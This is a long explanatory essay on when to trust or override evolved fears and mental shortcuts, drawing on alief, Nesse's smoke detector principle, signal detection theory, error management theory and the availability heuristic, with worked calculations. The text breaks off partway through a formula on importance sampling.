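# When to Override an Evolved Fear: Instinct, Availability and the Assessment of Risk

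## Evolved fears, mental shortcuts and the case for correcting them

A person can know that a glass viewing platform is safe and still be unable to step onto it. Fear of heights is a quick, involuntary response to danger. So is judging how likely an accident is by how easily examples come to mind. Both serve people well most of the time but go wrong in particular cases, and a person with better information can sometimes tell which ones. Psychology, evolutionary biology and decision theory all bear on when to go along with such a response and when to override it, meaning to act against it because of a reasoned assessment.

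The Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass horseshoe that opened in March 2007, extends 70 feet out from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Its operator, Grand Canyon West, advertises on its *Skywalk* page that it can hold seventy fully loaded 747 passenger jets. Hardly anyone who walks out there expects the floor to give way, yet in May 2007 a newspaper reporter watched one woman grip the glass wall with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, not daring to move toward the transparent middle. In *Alief and Belief*, the philosopher Gendler (2008) built an argument on this scene, a modern version of a puzzle about people at the edge of a precipice that Montaigne, Pascal and Hume had all discussed.

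### Feeling, belief and action

Gendler considers three explanations for the state of mind of visitors who hesitate on the Skywalk, and rejects each. They do not doubt that it is safe, because crossing it is nothing like playing Russian roulette, where the player discounts a small chance of disaster and hopes. They have not forgotten that the floor is solid, since anyone who had would do something far more dramatic than hesitate. They are not deceiving themselves either, because self-deceived people resist admitting the truth, while a frightened visitor will readily say that the platform is safe and would bet on it.

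Gendler argues that the sight of the drop directly triggers fear and the muscle movements of retreat, without involving the visitor's beliefs. On a wooden porch the same process goes unnoticed because what the visitor sees agrees with the belief that the boards will hold. Gendler coined the word "alief" for this combination of appearance, feeling and readiness to act. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, objects that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of the cases without a new kind of mental state. On either account, people can sincerely judge a place safe while feeling afraid of it and drawing back.

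An experiment at University College London gives a sense of how strong the effect is. In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025) used virtual reality to have people step out of an elevator onto a plank several hundred feet up, while a real plank lay on the floor under their feet. Participants had 20 seconds to do as they liked. On the first attempt, 8 of 159 people walked to the end, compared with 29 of 30 in a separate group shown the same plank at ground level. Balance and curiosity cannot explain a gap that large, since both groups had the same plank and no reward for walking it. Everyone knew the room had a solid floor, and over the fifteen attempts just under half of the high-plank group deliberately stepped off into the virtual drop at least once. The researchers had advised people with a very significant fear of heights not to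 sign up, so the gap in the general population may be wider.

How afraid people say they are does not always match how strongly their bodies react. Daugherty, Jacksack and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, ran 57 undergraduates through a similar virtual plank walk. Women's average score on a standard anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 20 to 80, rose from 34 to 54, and men's from 29 to 45. Heart rate and breathing also went up, but the students who reported the most fear were not the ones whose heart rates rose most. The team had physiological recordings from only 36 people and split them by sex, so it could easily have missed a modest link, though it would probably have detected a strong one.

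It therefore helps to judge the feeling of fear, the belief about the risk and the action separately, because each can be right or wrong on its own. The feeling is right when it is roughly in proportion to the danger, the belief is right when it matches the facts, and the action is right when it is sensible given what the person could know and what was at stake. The frightened visitor to the Skywalk has a correct belief about the risk but a fear out of proportion to it. Whether staying on the rim is a mistake depends on how much the visitor wanted the view.

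In two other cases, belief, feeling and action are mismatched in different ways. A walker who jumps back from a snake-like shape that proves to be a stick has a false belief for a moment, but the jump was a good action because it took only a second and the shape might have been a snake. *Mechanisms of False Alarm in Response to Fear Stimulus* uses a toy snake in the grass to define a false alarm, a defensive response when no danger is present. (The opposite error, no response when danger is present, is a miss.) A traveller choosing between flying and driving may board the plane terrified while holding a correct belief about the risk and doing the sensible thing. Another may feel calm at the wheel because the drive is familiar, but that calm is not evidence that the road is safe.

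### The terms

A *heuristic* is a quick rule of judgement that works well enough in most cases. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient mental processes, conscious or not, that ignore part of the information. For example, a diner who chooses the restaurant with the longest queue ignores the menu and the prices but usually gets decent food.

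A *bias* is an error in a predictable direction. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, use eyesight to show how a mental shortcut can produce one. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This rule has some validity because farther objects in any one scene do look more blurred. But people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days, so the direction of the error can be predicted from the weather.

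The *availability heuristic* is judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman mention people who estimate the risk of heart attack in middle age by recalling cases among their acquaintances, and drivers to whom a crash seems more likely for a while after they pass an overturned car. The overturned car is one accident among a great many and barely changes the odds of a crash on the rest of the drive.

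Those drivers leave out the *base rate*, which is how often an event occurs in a defined group, or per unit of exposure, before one considers the details of the case. Crashes per million miles is a base rate. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, participants read personality sketches from a group of 100 professionals and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. Some had been told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. With no sketch, people answered correctly, 70 or 30 per cent. Given a sketch that carried no useful information, both groups ignored the base rate and said 50 per cent.

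An *evolved adaptation* is a trait that spread because it helped the ancestors who had it leave more offspring. Coughing is one example, since it clears the airways of harmful material. Fear of heights is probably another, though biologists need more than a plausible explanation to establish that.

Finally, the *expected cost* of a choice is the sum of the costs of its possible bad outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If there is a 20 per cent chance of rain and rain would ruin a $60 pair of shoes, going out without an umbrella has an expected cost of $12. Carrying the umbrella is worthwhile for anyone who would pay less than $12 to avoid carrying it. In *The smoke detector principle*, the psychiatrist Nesse (2018) applies the same calculation to fleeing predators. Running is worthwhile whenever the probability that a lion is there exceeds the cost of running divided by the cost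 of being caught.

### The argument in four claims

The case for sometimes correcting a fear or a mental shortcut rests on four claims:

1. The response does well on average over the cases that shaped it.
2. It uses few cues, and so it errs in cases that one can identify.
3. Someone with more information can do better in those cases.
4. Overriding the response has an error rate of its own, so the choice is between two fallible guides.

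The claim that evolved fears and mental shortcuts have worked well on average covers two kinds of history. If fear of heights is an adaptation, the falls and near-falls of distant ancestors shaped it. The availability heuristic develops at least partly within a single lifetime. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it to lifelong experience that people recall common things faster than rare ones and imagine likely events more easily than unlikely ones. Both kinds of history took place under past conditions, so they support confidence now only so far as those conditions still hold.

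Some evidence suggests that a tendency to anxiety can help people survive. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites epidemiological studies in which people with a low tendency to anxiety survived less well over the long run than people in the middle of the range, partly because more of them had accidents in early adulthood. This counts against the idea that fear is mere noise, but it concerns anxiety in general and does not establish that any particular fear, such as that of heights or snakes, is at the right level. A commenter under the online essay *Your Evolved Intuitions* raised a standing weakness of evolutionary explanations, which is that a story fitted to the facts after the event explains little if someone could have told an equally good one for the opposite facts. Evolved traits are also never optimal by design, only reliable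 enough, according to *On aims and methods of psychiatry*.

Because a fear response uses few cues, its errors can be identified by looking for situations in which the cue and the danger do not occur together. On the Skywalk, visitors see a drop without the chance of falling that almost always accompanies it on a cliff. The Christian Science Monitor's report *At Grand Canyon skywalk, controversial twist on eco-tourism* describes early visitors who felt vertigo in their first steps and then relaxed, some enough to jump up and down. One of them said the change came from the floor feeling like any other floor. People can also fail to fear a danger that lacks the cue. *Your Evolved Intuitions* repeats a common observation from evolutionary psychology, that people readily fear snakes and spiders but not cars and electrical outlets.

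| Example | Cue | Where the cue misleads | Information that could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass platform | Sight of a long drop underfoot | A transparent floor carries the weight | Load tests, inspections, the record of earlier visitors |
| Flying or driving | Ease of recalling crashes | Recent or vivid crashes crowd out the rest | Deaths per mile or per trip for each |
| Snake-like shape | A winding outline on the ground | Sticks and toys share the outline | A second look from a safe distance |

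Nesse notes that better information can reduce the share of false alarms without any loss of safety, but the information has to bear on the danger and be something the fear response does not already use. A visitor can learn from the Skywalk's engineering record what the sight of the drop does not show, but being clever or calm, or deciding that fear is silly, adds no such information. There also has to be time to use the information. The visitor can spend an hour reading before stepping onto the platform, and the flight is usually weeks away, but the walker has a fraction of a second and does best to step back first and look afterwards.

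Overriding an instinct has its own error rate, which people easily forget because a reasoned mistake feels like reasoning while they are making it. As an invented example, suppose a walker meets 1,000 snake-like shapes, 10 of which are snakes, and stepping back always prevents a bite. Stepping back every time produces 990 false alarms and no bites. Now suppose the walker learns to judge each shape at a glance and steps back only from apparent snakes. The walker never mistakes a stick for a snake, but takes 1 snake in 10 for a stick. The walker is now right 999 times in 1,000 and gets bitten once. If each needless step back takes a second, the walker has saved about sixteen and a half minutes in exchange for a snakebite, which few people would accept.

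The result depends on the size of the losses. Refusing every flight for life is a far greater loss than taking 990 steps on a path, so a reasoned override that is right 999 times in 1,000 could be worthwhile for flying. Researchers also dispute whether a heuristic's bias is a defect at all, which complicates the comparison. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that a biased mind can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased one with more resources.

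### Adaptive, accurate and good for you

The fact that a fear evolved does not settle whether to trust it, though people often defend fears on that basis. Natural selection favours traits that lead their bearers to leave more descendants, and it favours true beliefs and pleasant lives only where they increase that number. The review *Randolph M. Nesse, Good Reasons for Bad Feelings* quotes Nesse's blunt claim that selection built human brains and bodies for reproduction, leaving people far less happy as a result.

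A response can be adaptive, accurate or good for you without being the other two. An alarm that sends an animal running from a hundred harmless noises for every predator is a very inaccurate detector but may be highly adaptive. *The evolution of personality disorders* explains that where a false alarm does far less harm than a miss, selection reduces the net harm from mistakes rather than their number. The same review points out that "excessive" fear therefore means different things to a clinician and to an evolutionary biologist. Frequent alarms can be part of the system's normal working and still spoil someone's sleep, work and friendships. Harm of this kind is widespread, and the common estimate is that about 15 per cent of people worldwide have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives.

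Something can also be good for a person without helping him reproduce. A man who gets over a fear of flying and visits his sister abroad every year is better off, however many children he has. When he decides whether to fly, he can weigh the visits, the hours of dread and the small chance of a crash by how much they matter to him, which may differ from how much they would have mattered in the conditions that shaped his fear.

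## Why a well-tuned alarm gives many false alarms

People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast, because one that ignored burnt toast would also be slower to detect a real fire. They accept a minute of annoyance from each false alarm because a missed fire can kill. Nesse's smoke detector principle extends this reasoning to the body's defences. When a defence does little harm and the danger is serious and hard to detect, even the best possible system will often go off unnecessarily. Panic, pain, coughing and vomiting all meet these conditions. The principle follows from a short calculation, which also shows its limits. Those limits matter because the principle can seem to justify any fear.

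### The threshold

An impala hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not so loud that it must be a lion. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, works through this example. The impala can run or stay, and the lion is there or it is not, which makes four outcomes:

| | Lion present | No lion |
|---|---|---|
| Impala runs | Hit: costs C_D | False alarm: costs C_D |
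| Impala stays | Miss: costs C_H | Correct rejection: costs nothing |

C_D is the cost of the defence, here the energy the impala burns by running. C_H is the cost of the harm if a lion attacks when the impala has not run. The table assumes that running always saves the impala.

Let p be the probability that the noise came from a lion. An impala that runs pays C_D whether or not a lion is there. An impala that stays pays C_H with probability p and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected cost is p × C_H. Running is the cheaper choice when C_D is less than p × C_H. Dividing both sides by C_H gives the response threshold:

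p > C_D / C_H

Nesse supposes that a flight uses 300 kilocalories and that an attack does harm equivalent to 300,000 on average. The impala should then run from any noise that has more than a one in a thousand chance of being a lion. In Nesse's later, shorter account, the figures are 100 and 10,000 calories, which raises the threshold to 1 per cent. All four figures are illustrative. Biologists can measure the energy that a flight uses, but the expected harm from staying put is much harder to estimate because it depends on how common predators are and how easily the individual could still get away.

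An impala can respond to risk without calculating it, as long as its nervous system reacts more readily to noises that are more likely to mean a lion. Natural selection can then set the threshold for running, because lions eat animals that run too late, and those that run too early waste food.

Few defences protect completely. *What's Your Law?* (Nesse, 2004) gives the general rule that a defence is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the burden of using it. If running only halved the harm from an attack, the 300-kilocalorie flight would be worthwhile above a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.001. A response that gives no protection is never worthwhile, however great the danger. Gripping the armrests through turbulence takes little effort, but it does nothing to prevent a crash, so no probability of crashing could justify it under this rule.

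The rule can also count against a precaution that looks trivial. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, but Nesse estimates that the chance of a fire engine using a particular hydrant on a particular day is below 1 in 100,000. A day's parking may be worth more than 1/100,000 of the extra damage that a parked car might cause. Nesse suspects that towns would be safer if they put parking meters beside the hydrants and gave the money to the fire department.

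Fear also comes in degrees, which the all-or-nothing table leaves out. For graded defences such as fever or anxiety, Nesse supposes that the harm a defence does rises in proportion to its strength, while the harm it fails to prevent falls steeply at first and then levels off. The best strength minimises the total harm. In one of Nesse's illustrative curves, the best strength is about 4.4 units. A response three units too weak raises the total harm by about 70 per cent, and one three units too strong raises it by about 14 per cent. A system that cannot hit the best strength exactly therefore does better to aim high. The opposite holds when too much of the defence is itself dangerous, as with a fever high enough to cause seizures.

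### How many of the alarms are false

Nesse writes that out of 1,000 flights at a threshold of 0.001, an average of 999 will be false alarms. The shorter account likewise concludes that 99 per cent of responses will be false at a threshold of 1 per cent. Both figures are correct for noises exactly at the threshold, which have one chance in a thousand, or in a hundred, of being made by a lion. But the impala also runs from louder noises, some of which are almost certainly made by lions. So at a threshold of 0.001, on average at most 999 in 1,000 flights will be false alarms, and the actual share may be much lower.

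How much lower depends on how well the noises distinguish lions from everything else. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of decisions made on uncertain evidence, gives a way to calculate this. Suppose loudness is the only cue. The loudness of harmless noises and of lion noises follows two overlapping bell curves with the same spread, but the lion noises have a higher average. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (read "d-prime"). At a d′ of 0, lions sound like everything else. At 2, the average lion noise is louder than about 98 per cent of harmless noises, and at 4 it is louder than all but about 3 in 100,000.

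The problem is to find the loudness at which running should start. For any given loudness, the likelihood ratio is the probability of that loudness from a lion divided by its probability from a harmless source. Let π be the share of all noises that come from lions. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a particular noise is a lion equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by π/(1−π). The threshold p > C_D/C_H, put in the form of odds, is p/(1−p) > C_D/(C_H−C_D). Combining the two gives the criterion for running:

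likelihood ratio > [(1−π)/π] × [C_D/(C_H−C_D)]

The first bracket grows as danger becomes rarer, so the evidence has to be stronger, but the second shrinks as the harm grows, so weaker evidence is enough. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) gives a general version with a separate payoff for each of the four outcomes, which reduces to this one for the payoffs in the table.

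Nesse's first worked case has equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cues, a defence that costs 1 and a harm that costs 10. The criterion should be 1/9, but Nesse gives 1/11, the figure obtained by adding the two costs where the formula subtracts them. The error makes little difference. At a d′ of 2, correcting it reduces false alarms from 57.9 to 53.9 per cent of harmless cues and raises misses from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of dangerous ones.

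In the next cases, the harm is 1,000 times as bad as fleeing, so the impala should again run when the chance of a lion is at least one in a thousand. With a d′ of 2 and equal numbers of lions and harmless noises, it should run from 99.3 per cent of the harmless noises and will miss about four lions in a million. Yet only about half of its flights are false alarms, because half of the noises are lions. If lions make only one noise in ten, 89 per cent of flights are false alarms. The share would reach 99.9 per cent only if nearly every noise it fled had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a lion, for example if all noises sounded alike and one in a thousand was a lion.

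### What better information buys

Nesse then raises d′ from 2 to 4, keeping lions at one noise in ten and the harm at 1,000 times the cost of running, and concludes that better discrimination helps "only a little". According to the paper, false alarms fall from 89 to 65 per cent of all responses, while the false-alarm rate for harmless cues stays the same. These claims are inconsistent, because if the impala still ran from 91 per cent of harmless noises, about 89 per cent of its flights would still be false alarms. Recalculating from the criterion confirms the 65 per cent but gives a false-alarm rate of 21 per cent.

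The table shows results for 10,000 noises, 1,000 of them from lions. For comparison, it also includes an impala that runs from everything and one that always knows what made the noise.

| | Runs every time | d′ = 2 | d′ = 4 | Always knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms (of 9,000 harmless noises) | 9,000 | about 8,210 (91%) | about 1,850 (21%) | 0 |
| Misses (of 1,000 lions) | 0 | 0.4 (0.04%) | 0.7 (0.07%) | 0 |
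| Share of flights that are false | 90% | 89% | 65% | 0% |
| Average cost per noise, in flights | 1 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The average loss per noise, measured in flights, is made up of the flights themselves and the rare misses, each counted as 1,000 flights. At a d′ of 2 the impala runs from 92 per cent of noises, which adds 0.92, and misses add 0.04. At a d′ of 4 it runs from 28 per cent, and misses add 0.07. The poorer alarm is therefore hardly better than running every time, while the sharper one removes almost two thirds of the loss. The share of flights that are false, the figure Nesse relied on, shows little of this gain because the total number of flights also falls, from about 9,210 to about 2,850.

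Misses rise slightly with the sharper alarm because, when lions stand out more clearly, an impala minimises its average loss by waiting for a louder noise. It then misses a few more lions but makes many fewer wasted flights. An impala that kept its misses at 0.04 per cent would still run from only 26 per cent of harmless noises, with an average loss of 0.37. This supports Nesse's later view that better information need not reduce safety.

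We don't know how far apart the two distributions lie for real fears. Nesse looked for data on the cues that animals' defences respond to and found none. Because these alarms do not go off constantly, Nesse infers that danger and noise must usually be separable, but adds that the amount of anxiety people feel without apparent danger suggests a good deal of overlap for some cues. The model therefore shows that frequent false alarms are compatible with good design, but not that any particular fear is well designed, since a badly set alarm would also go off often. It also explains why looking something up can be worth the trouble, since this helps a person tell danger from noise, as a higher d′ does for the impala.

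### Thresholds that move

Animals adjust their alarm threshold with experience. If a cue keeps turning up and no harm follows, the response to it weakens, and Nesse explains exposure therapy for phobias as an adjustment of this kind. It also makes sense for a narrow escape to lower the threshold, because the escape is evidence that predators are about and that the margin of safety is thin. People who have had a panic attack become more cautious and more prone to further attacks, as if they had escaped from a predator. Nesse suggests that panic disorder may be a runaway version of this process, in which each false alarm lowers the threshold for the next.

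Trimmer and colleagues show that when an animal has to make the same decision repeatedly, it can be best to run less readily as danger becomes more common. The criterion implies the opposite, since a larger π shrinks the first bracket. They modelled a forager that uses one unit of reserves in each period and gains two if it feeds. It dies if it feeds while a predator is present or if its reserves run out, and it can reproduce once it has stored ten units. As the share of dangerous periods rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the best policy was to run only from stronger signals of danger.

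Hiding uses up reserves, so a forager that hides now has to feed later, when it is hungrier and predators are just as common. If danger is rare, it can run and make up the lost meal. Trimmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which cichlid fish that had experienced high background risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues. If a dangerous spell is likely to pass soon, however, the forager does better to hide until it does. In the same way, a driver can sensibly wait out a storm, but if the only road to work is always dangerous, staying at home on Monday doesn't make Tuesday's drive safer.

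The standard formula still suits a one-off decision, such as whether to step onto a glass platform on holiday. For fears that come up every day, it also has to include what each response uses up, which for people may be money, work or the patience of friends.

### Error management theory

The same reasoning may apply to judgements as well as reflexes. *Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000) proposed that when one of two mistakes regularly harmed our ancestors more than the other, selection would have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one, even if this meant more mistakes overall. The paper offered this as an alternative to the view that errors of judgement reflect flaws or limits in the mind's design. Since two kinds of mistake are hardly ever equally harmful, the theory predicts biases in almost every area of life.

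Haselton and Buss tested this idea on courtship. A man who wrongly thought a woman was interested in him lost some time, while a man who missed a woman's interest lost a chance to have a child. For a woman, trusting a man who then left could mean raising a child alone, while doubting a sincere man might only have made him try harder. Haselton and Buss therefore expected men to overestimate women's sexual interest and women to underestimate men's willingness to commit.

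In the first study, 217 undergraduates rated their agreement with statements, such as that men tend to be afraid of long-term commitments, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on average, and men rated it at 3.96. The sexes did not differ reliably in their ratings of women's avoidance of commitment. Men also saw more sexual interest in behaviour such as smiling at someone at a party, rating it 3.70 against women's 3.39. A second study, of 289 people, again found that women were sceptical of men's commitment. It also tested the prediction that men would read their own sisters' intentions correctly, and found a condition in which men's overestimate was corrected.

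Researchers already knew about the men's bias, but the theory predicted the women's scepticism in advance, which made it the more demanding test. However, a half-point gap between women's and men's opinions of men does not show which sex is mistaken. Haselton and Buss acknowledge that no instrument measures intentions directly. They use people's ratings of themselves and of their own sex as the standard, and both kinds of rating may be too favourable.

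The evidence is stronger where the right answer is known. *The Paranoid Optimist*, by Haselton and Nettle, reviews experiments by the psychologist John Neuhoff in which loudspeakers moved along cables. Listeners judged a sound that was getting louder to be closer and faster-moving than an equally distant one that was getting fainter. Being ready too early for an approaching object does little harm, but being ready too late can mean a collision. In other experiments, people overestimated how often electric shocks came with pictures of snakes and spiders, but not with pictures of flowers, mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets, which can deliver shocks. The effect was strongest in people who already feared the animals, though less fearful people also showed it when snake pictures became more frequent.

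A single bout of nausea after a meal can put a person or animal off that food for years, even if the illness came hours later and had another cause. The lasting loss of a safe food does less harm than eating a deadly toxin. Vampire bats do not form taste aversions, and they have little use for them because they live on fresh blood from live hosts. If the bias exists because false alarms do less harm than missed dangers, it should be absent where it brings no benefit, and the bats are one of the few cases that show this.

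Haselton and Nettle also express the theory mathematically, using a walker who sees something long and thin in a world with nine sticks for every snake. Moving away from a stick is a loss of 1 unit. If ignoring a snake were also a loss of 1, the walker should move only if the shape is more than 9 times as likely to come from a snake as from a stick. If the loss were 10, this required likelihood ratio would fall to 0.9 by their equation, although they print 0.82. At a loss of 50 it is 0.18, so the walker should step back even from a shape five times as likely to come from a stick as from a snake. Because sticks are also nine times as common, a shape at the 0.18 threshold has only about a 2 per cent chance of being a snake.

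Their title refers to two proverbs that seem to contradict each other, "better safe than sorry" and "nothing ventured, nothing gained". In the theory, which one applies in each area of life depends on how bad each kind of mistake is there, and this makes the theory both broad and hard to test. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues list studies and arguments that arrived at the same logic, often without citing one another, from Pascal's wager on the existence of God to models of animal signalling and international conflict. They suggest that most, if not all, psychological biases can be understood in this way. That so many people reached the same result shows that the mathematics is sound. To show that a particular human bias arose this way, a researcher also has to estimate, independently of the bias, how bad each kind of mistake was, because otherwise almost any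 bias can be explained by choosing suitable values.

### Whether caution needs a distorted belief

A person can step back from a shape that has a 2 per cent chance of being a snake while knowing that it is probably a stick. This point is central to McKay and Efferson's criticism in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010). They distinguish a bias in behaviour, where a person makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, from a bias in belief, where a person's estimate departs systematically from what the evidence supports. When one mistake does more harm than the other, that difference explains the bias in behaviour without requiring a bias in belief.

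Their example is a man in a bar who will approach a woman if he thinks there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will welcome it. Suppose he knows that exactly 2 per cent of women would. He approaches every woman he meets and fails 98 per cent of the time, though he has no false beliefs. Coughing is a simpler case. People often cough when nothing needs clearing, but that is no reason to think the cough came from misjudging the evidence. If error management theory claimed only that behaviour should lean towards the less harmful mistake, it would repeat what economists have long said about maximising expected value.

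A small difference between the losses from the two errors is enough to lower the threshold for acting considerably. In McKay and Efferson's model, if choices always follow the better expected payoff, a person should act once the probability of danger reaches 1/(1+z), where z is the loss from the worse error divided by the loss from the milder one, each measured against the right choice. The threshold is 50 per cent when the losses are equal, 25 per cent when one is three times the other, and 1 per cent when the ratio is 99, so most of the drop occurs at low ratios.

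A distorted belief also leads to mistakes that cautious behaviour alone does not. Someone who correctly puts the chance of a snake at 2 per cent can step back on the path and still decide to gather firewood there, while someone convinced that every stick is a snake would get the firewood decision wrong too. McKay and Efferson point out that the ideal listener would accurately estimate when an approaching sound will arrive and then get ready early. Selection could favour a distorted estimate only if something had prevented the accurate one from evolving. In their view, error management theory needs this assumption, which its supporters had not stated.

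Johnson and colleagues, including Haselton, describe such constraints. People often cannot keep track of how probable the two mistakes are or how much harm each would do, and working this out on the spot would be slow and prone to error. A distorted estimate might have required fewer of the brain's resources, allowed quicker action, or evolved more easily from what already existed. Selection also works by small improvements, so it would not have produced an accurate system if an intermediate stage was worse than the existing system.

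The argument about speed applies better to jumping away from a snake than to deciding to book a flight. McKay and Efferson also see a tension with another idea popular among evolutionary psychologists, that the mind consists of many specialised systems. If those systems were largely independent, selection could have tuned each one separately, and we would have less reason to expect one to lose accuracy for the sake of another. They think a more promising explanation is that accurate estimates in every area would have required brain circuits that used too many resources.

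Efferson, McKay and Fehr later tried to separate the two kinds of bias in an experiment, reported in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020). They had 670 people in Zurich guess, for real money, whether a hidden state was red or blue. The state was red one time in three, and before guessing each person saw a private signal that was right 60 per cent of the time. In some sessions a wrong guess cost twice as much when the state was red. In some sessions the instructions described the payoffs under red as rewards and punishments from "we". The researchers hoped this wording would trigger a readiness to suspect that unseen agents are at work, a bias that some psychologists think people evolved.

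Doubling the cost of missing red made people guess red much more often, while the wording had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that people shift their choices when the costs they face change, without any special ancestral bias. It is weaker evidence against evolved biases in general, because the study tested a single bias with a few words on a screen, and a bias tuned to rustling bushes might not respond to instructions in an economics laboratory. The mathematical model published with the experiment also bears on correcting a fear, because it implies that a biased reading of the evidence consistently pushes beliefs away from the truth only if the bias is strong. With a weaker bias, beliefs usually still move toward the truth as evidence builds up, though they may stop short of it.

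Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, accepts that people may inherit biases in perception and emotion, such as those in how they hear approaching sounds or the tendency to see a height as greater from the top than from the bottom. But Fox argues that people learn their biases about things they cannot directly perceive, such as whether a man is honest. Women past the menopause and those keenly interested in a committed relationship do not show the scepticism about commitment, which Fox takes as a sign that women acquire it by weighing how much each mistake would harm them. But an inherited system could also respond to age and circumstances, so this pattern does not settle whether the scepticism is learned. Fox concedes that both accounts rest on weak inferences from a plausible selection pressure to an evolved ability.

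For someone deciding whether to trust a fear, which part of the judgement a bias affects matters more than whether the bias is inherited. McKay and Efferson show that the same cautious behaviour can come from overestimating the danger's probability, overestimating its cost relative to the cost of caution, or wrongly believing that the costs are unequal in this case. An observer can't tell which from the behaviour alone. One person may refuse to fly because they think crashes are common, and accident figures could change their mind, while another may know the figures and still dread dying in a plane far more than dying in a car.

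## Why some dangers come to mind easily and others do not

People who think plane crashes are common have rarely counted them. Crashes seem frequent because several come easily to mind. This effect, called the availability heuristic, is the usual explanation for why people overestimate spectacular dangers and underestimate quiet ones. The explanation is partly right, because memory does favour some dangers for reasons unrelated to how often they occur, and there is a good argument that it should. But the best-known evidence that this distorts people's beliefs about what kills them comes from one 1978 study, and later data mostly do not show the same pattern.

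### How ease of recall tracks frequency, and what breaks the link

Repetition strengthens associations in memory. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this perhaps the oldest law of memory and proposed that people using the availability heuristic apply it in reverse, judging how often something happens by the strength of the association.

People can judge how easily they could recall examples without actually recalling them. In one study, 28 participants had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. For other categories, they had two minutes to name as many members as they could. Across sixteen categories, the average estimates and the average numbers produced correlated at 0.93. The feeling of ease is therefore a quick and accurate guide to how many examples a person can recall, and people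 misjudge frequency from it only when something other than frequency has made the examples easy or hard to recall.

The way people search their memory can make some things come to mind more easily than others. It is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place, although a typical English text has about twice as many words with K in third place. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about five consonants that all occur more often in third place than in first. Of these people, 105 thought the first place was more common for most of the letters, and the typical estimate was that a letter appeared twice as often in first place as in third. Paying people for accuracy in a version of the task made no difference.

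Fame has a similar effect. Participants heard a recorded list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Some then wrote down all the names they could recall, averaging 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

When people have no examples to remember, they judge how common something is by how easily they can imagine examples. Ten people can form as many committees of eight as of two, since every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight. But five separate pairs are easy to picture, while any two committees of eight share at least six members and are hard to tell apart. People's estimates of the number of possible committees fell as the committees got larger. The same may happen with dangers that a person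 has to imagine, because an accident with a simple, distinct story is easier to imagine than one that needs several dull failures in a row.

Expectations also affect what people think they have seen together. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman in which people looked at patients' drawings paired with diagnoses. Participants reported that suspicious patients often drew peculiar eyes, because the participants associated suspicion with eyes. They continued to believe this even when the pairs they saw showed the opposite relationship. Someone who already associates a place with danger may likewise remember more trouble there than there was, and feel that experience supports the fear.

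Tversky and Kahneman did not think that people always judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. People sometimes seem to keep a rough running count, or work out a rate from what they know of the process, and in experiments on simple repeated events they are often quite accurate.

### An argument for over-recalling disasters

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that a mind with little time ought to think of extreme outcomes more often than they happen, so availability may not be the flaw that these results suggest. A risky choice has more possible outcomes than anyone can consider, so a person imagines only a few of them, each called a *sample*.

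The obvious way to sample outcomes is to let each come to mind as often as it occurs, which Lieder and colleagues call *representative sampling*. It favours no outcome and gives the right answer over a great many samples, but it can fail badly with only a few. Their example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Compared with refusing, playing brings a thrill with a utility of +1 with probability 5/6 and death, with a utility of −1,000,000,000, with probability 1/6, where utility measures how good or bad an outcome is for the player. The average is about −167 million, so the player should refuse. One imagined death outweighs all the imagined thrills, so anyone who imagines death even once will refuse. The chance of imagining only thrills in n samples is (5/6)ⁿ. With three samples that is 58 per cent, and a player needs 51 samples to refuse at least 99.99 per cent of the time.

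A person has to imagine far more outcomes before a rarer disaster is likely to be among them. Suppose riding a motorcycle without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss, and every other outcome is worth between −1 and +1. The expected loss is about 1,000, so the ride is a bad bet. The chance that at least one of n representative samples is the disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. This reaches one half at almost 700,000 samples, which would take eight days at one imagined outcome per second.

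*Importance sampling*, a standard method in statistics, avoids this problem by oversampling whatever matters, then correcting for the oversampling. A pollster who wants reliable figures for a small region may interview ten times its share of voters there, then count each response as a tenth of a response in the national total. If an outcome o has probability p(o) but is sampled with probability q(o), each sample of it gets the weight p(o)/q(o). The estimate is the weighted average of the sampled utilities.

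The remaining question is how much to oversample each outcome. Lieder and colleagues use a known result for the choice of q that makes the estimate vary least from one attempt to the next:

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δu(o) − E[Δu]|

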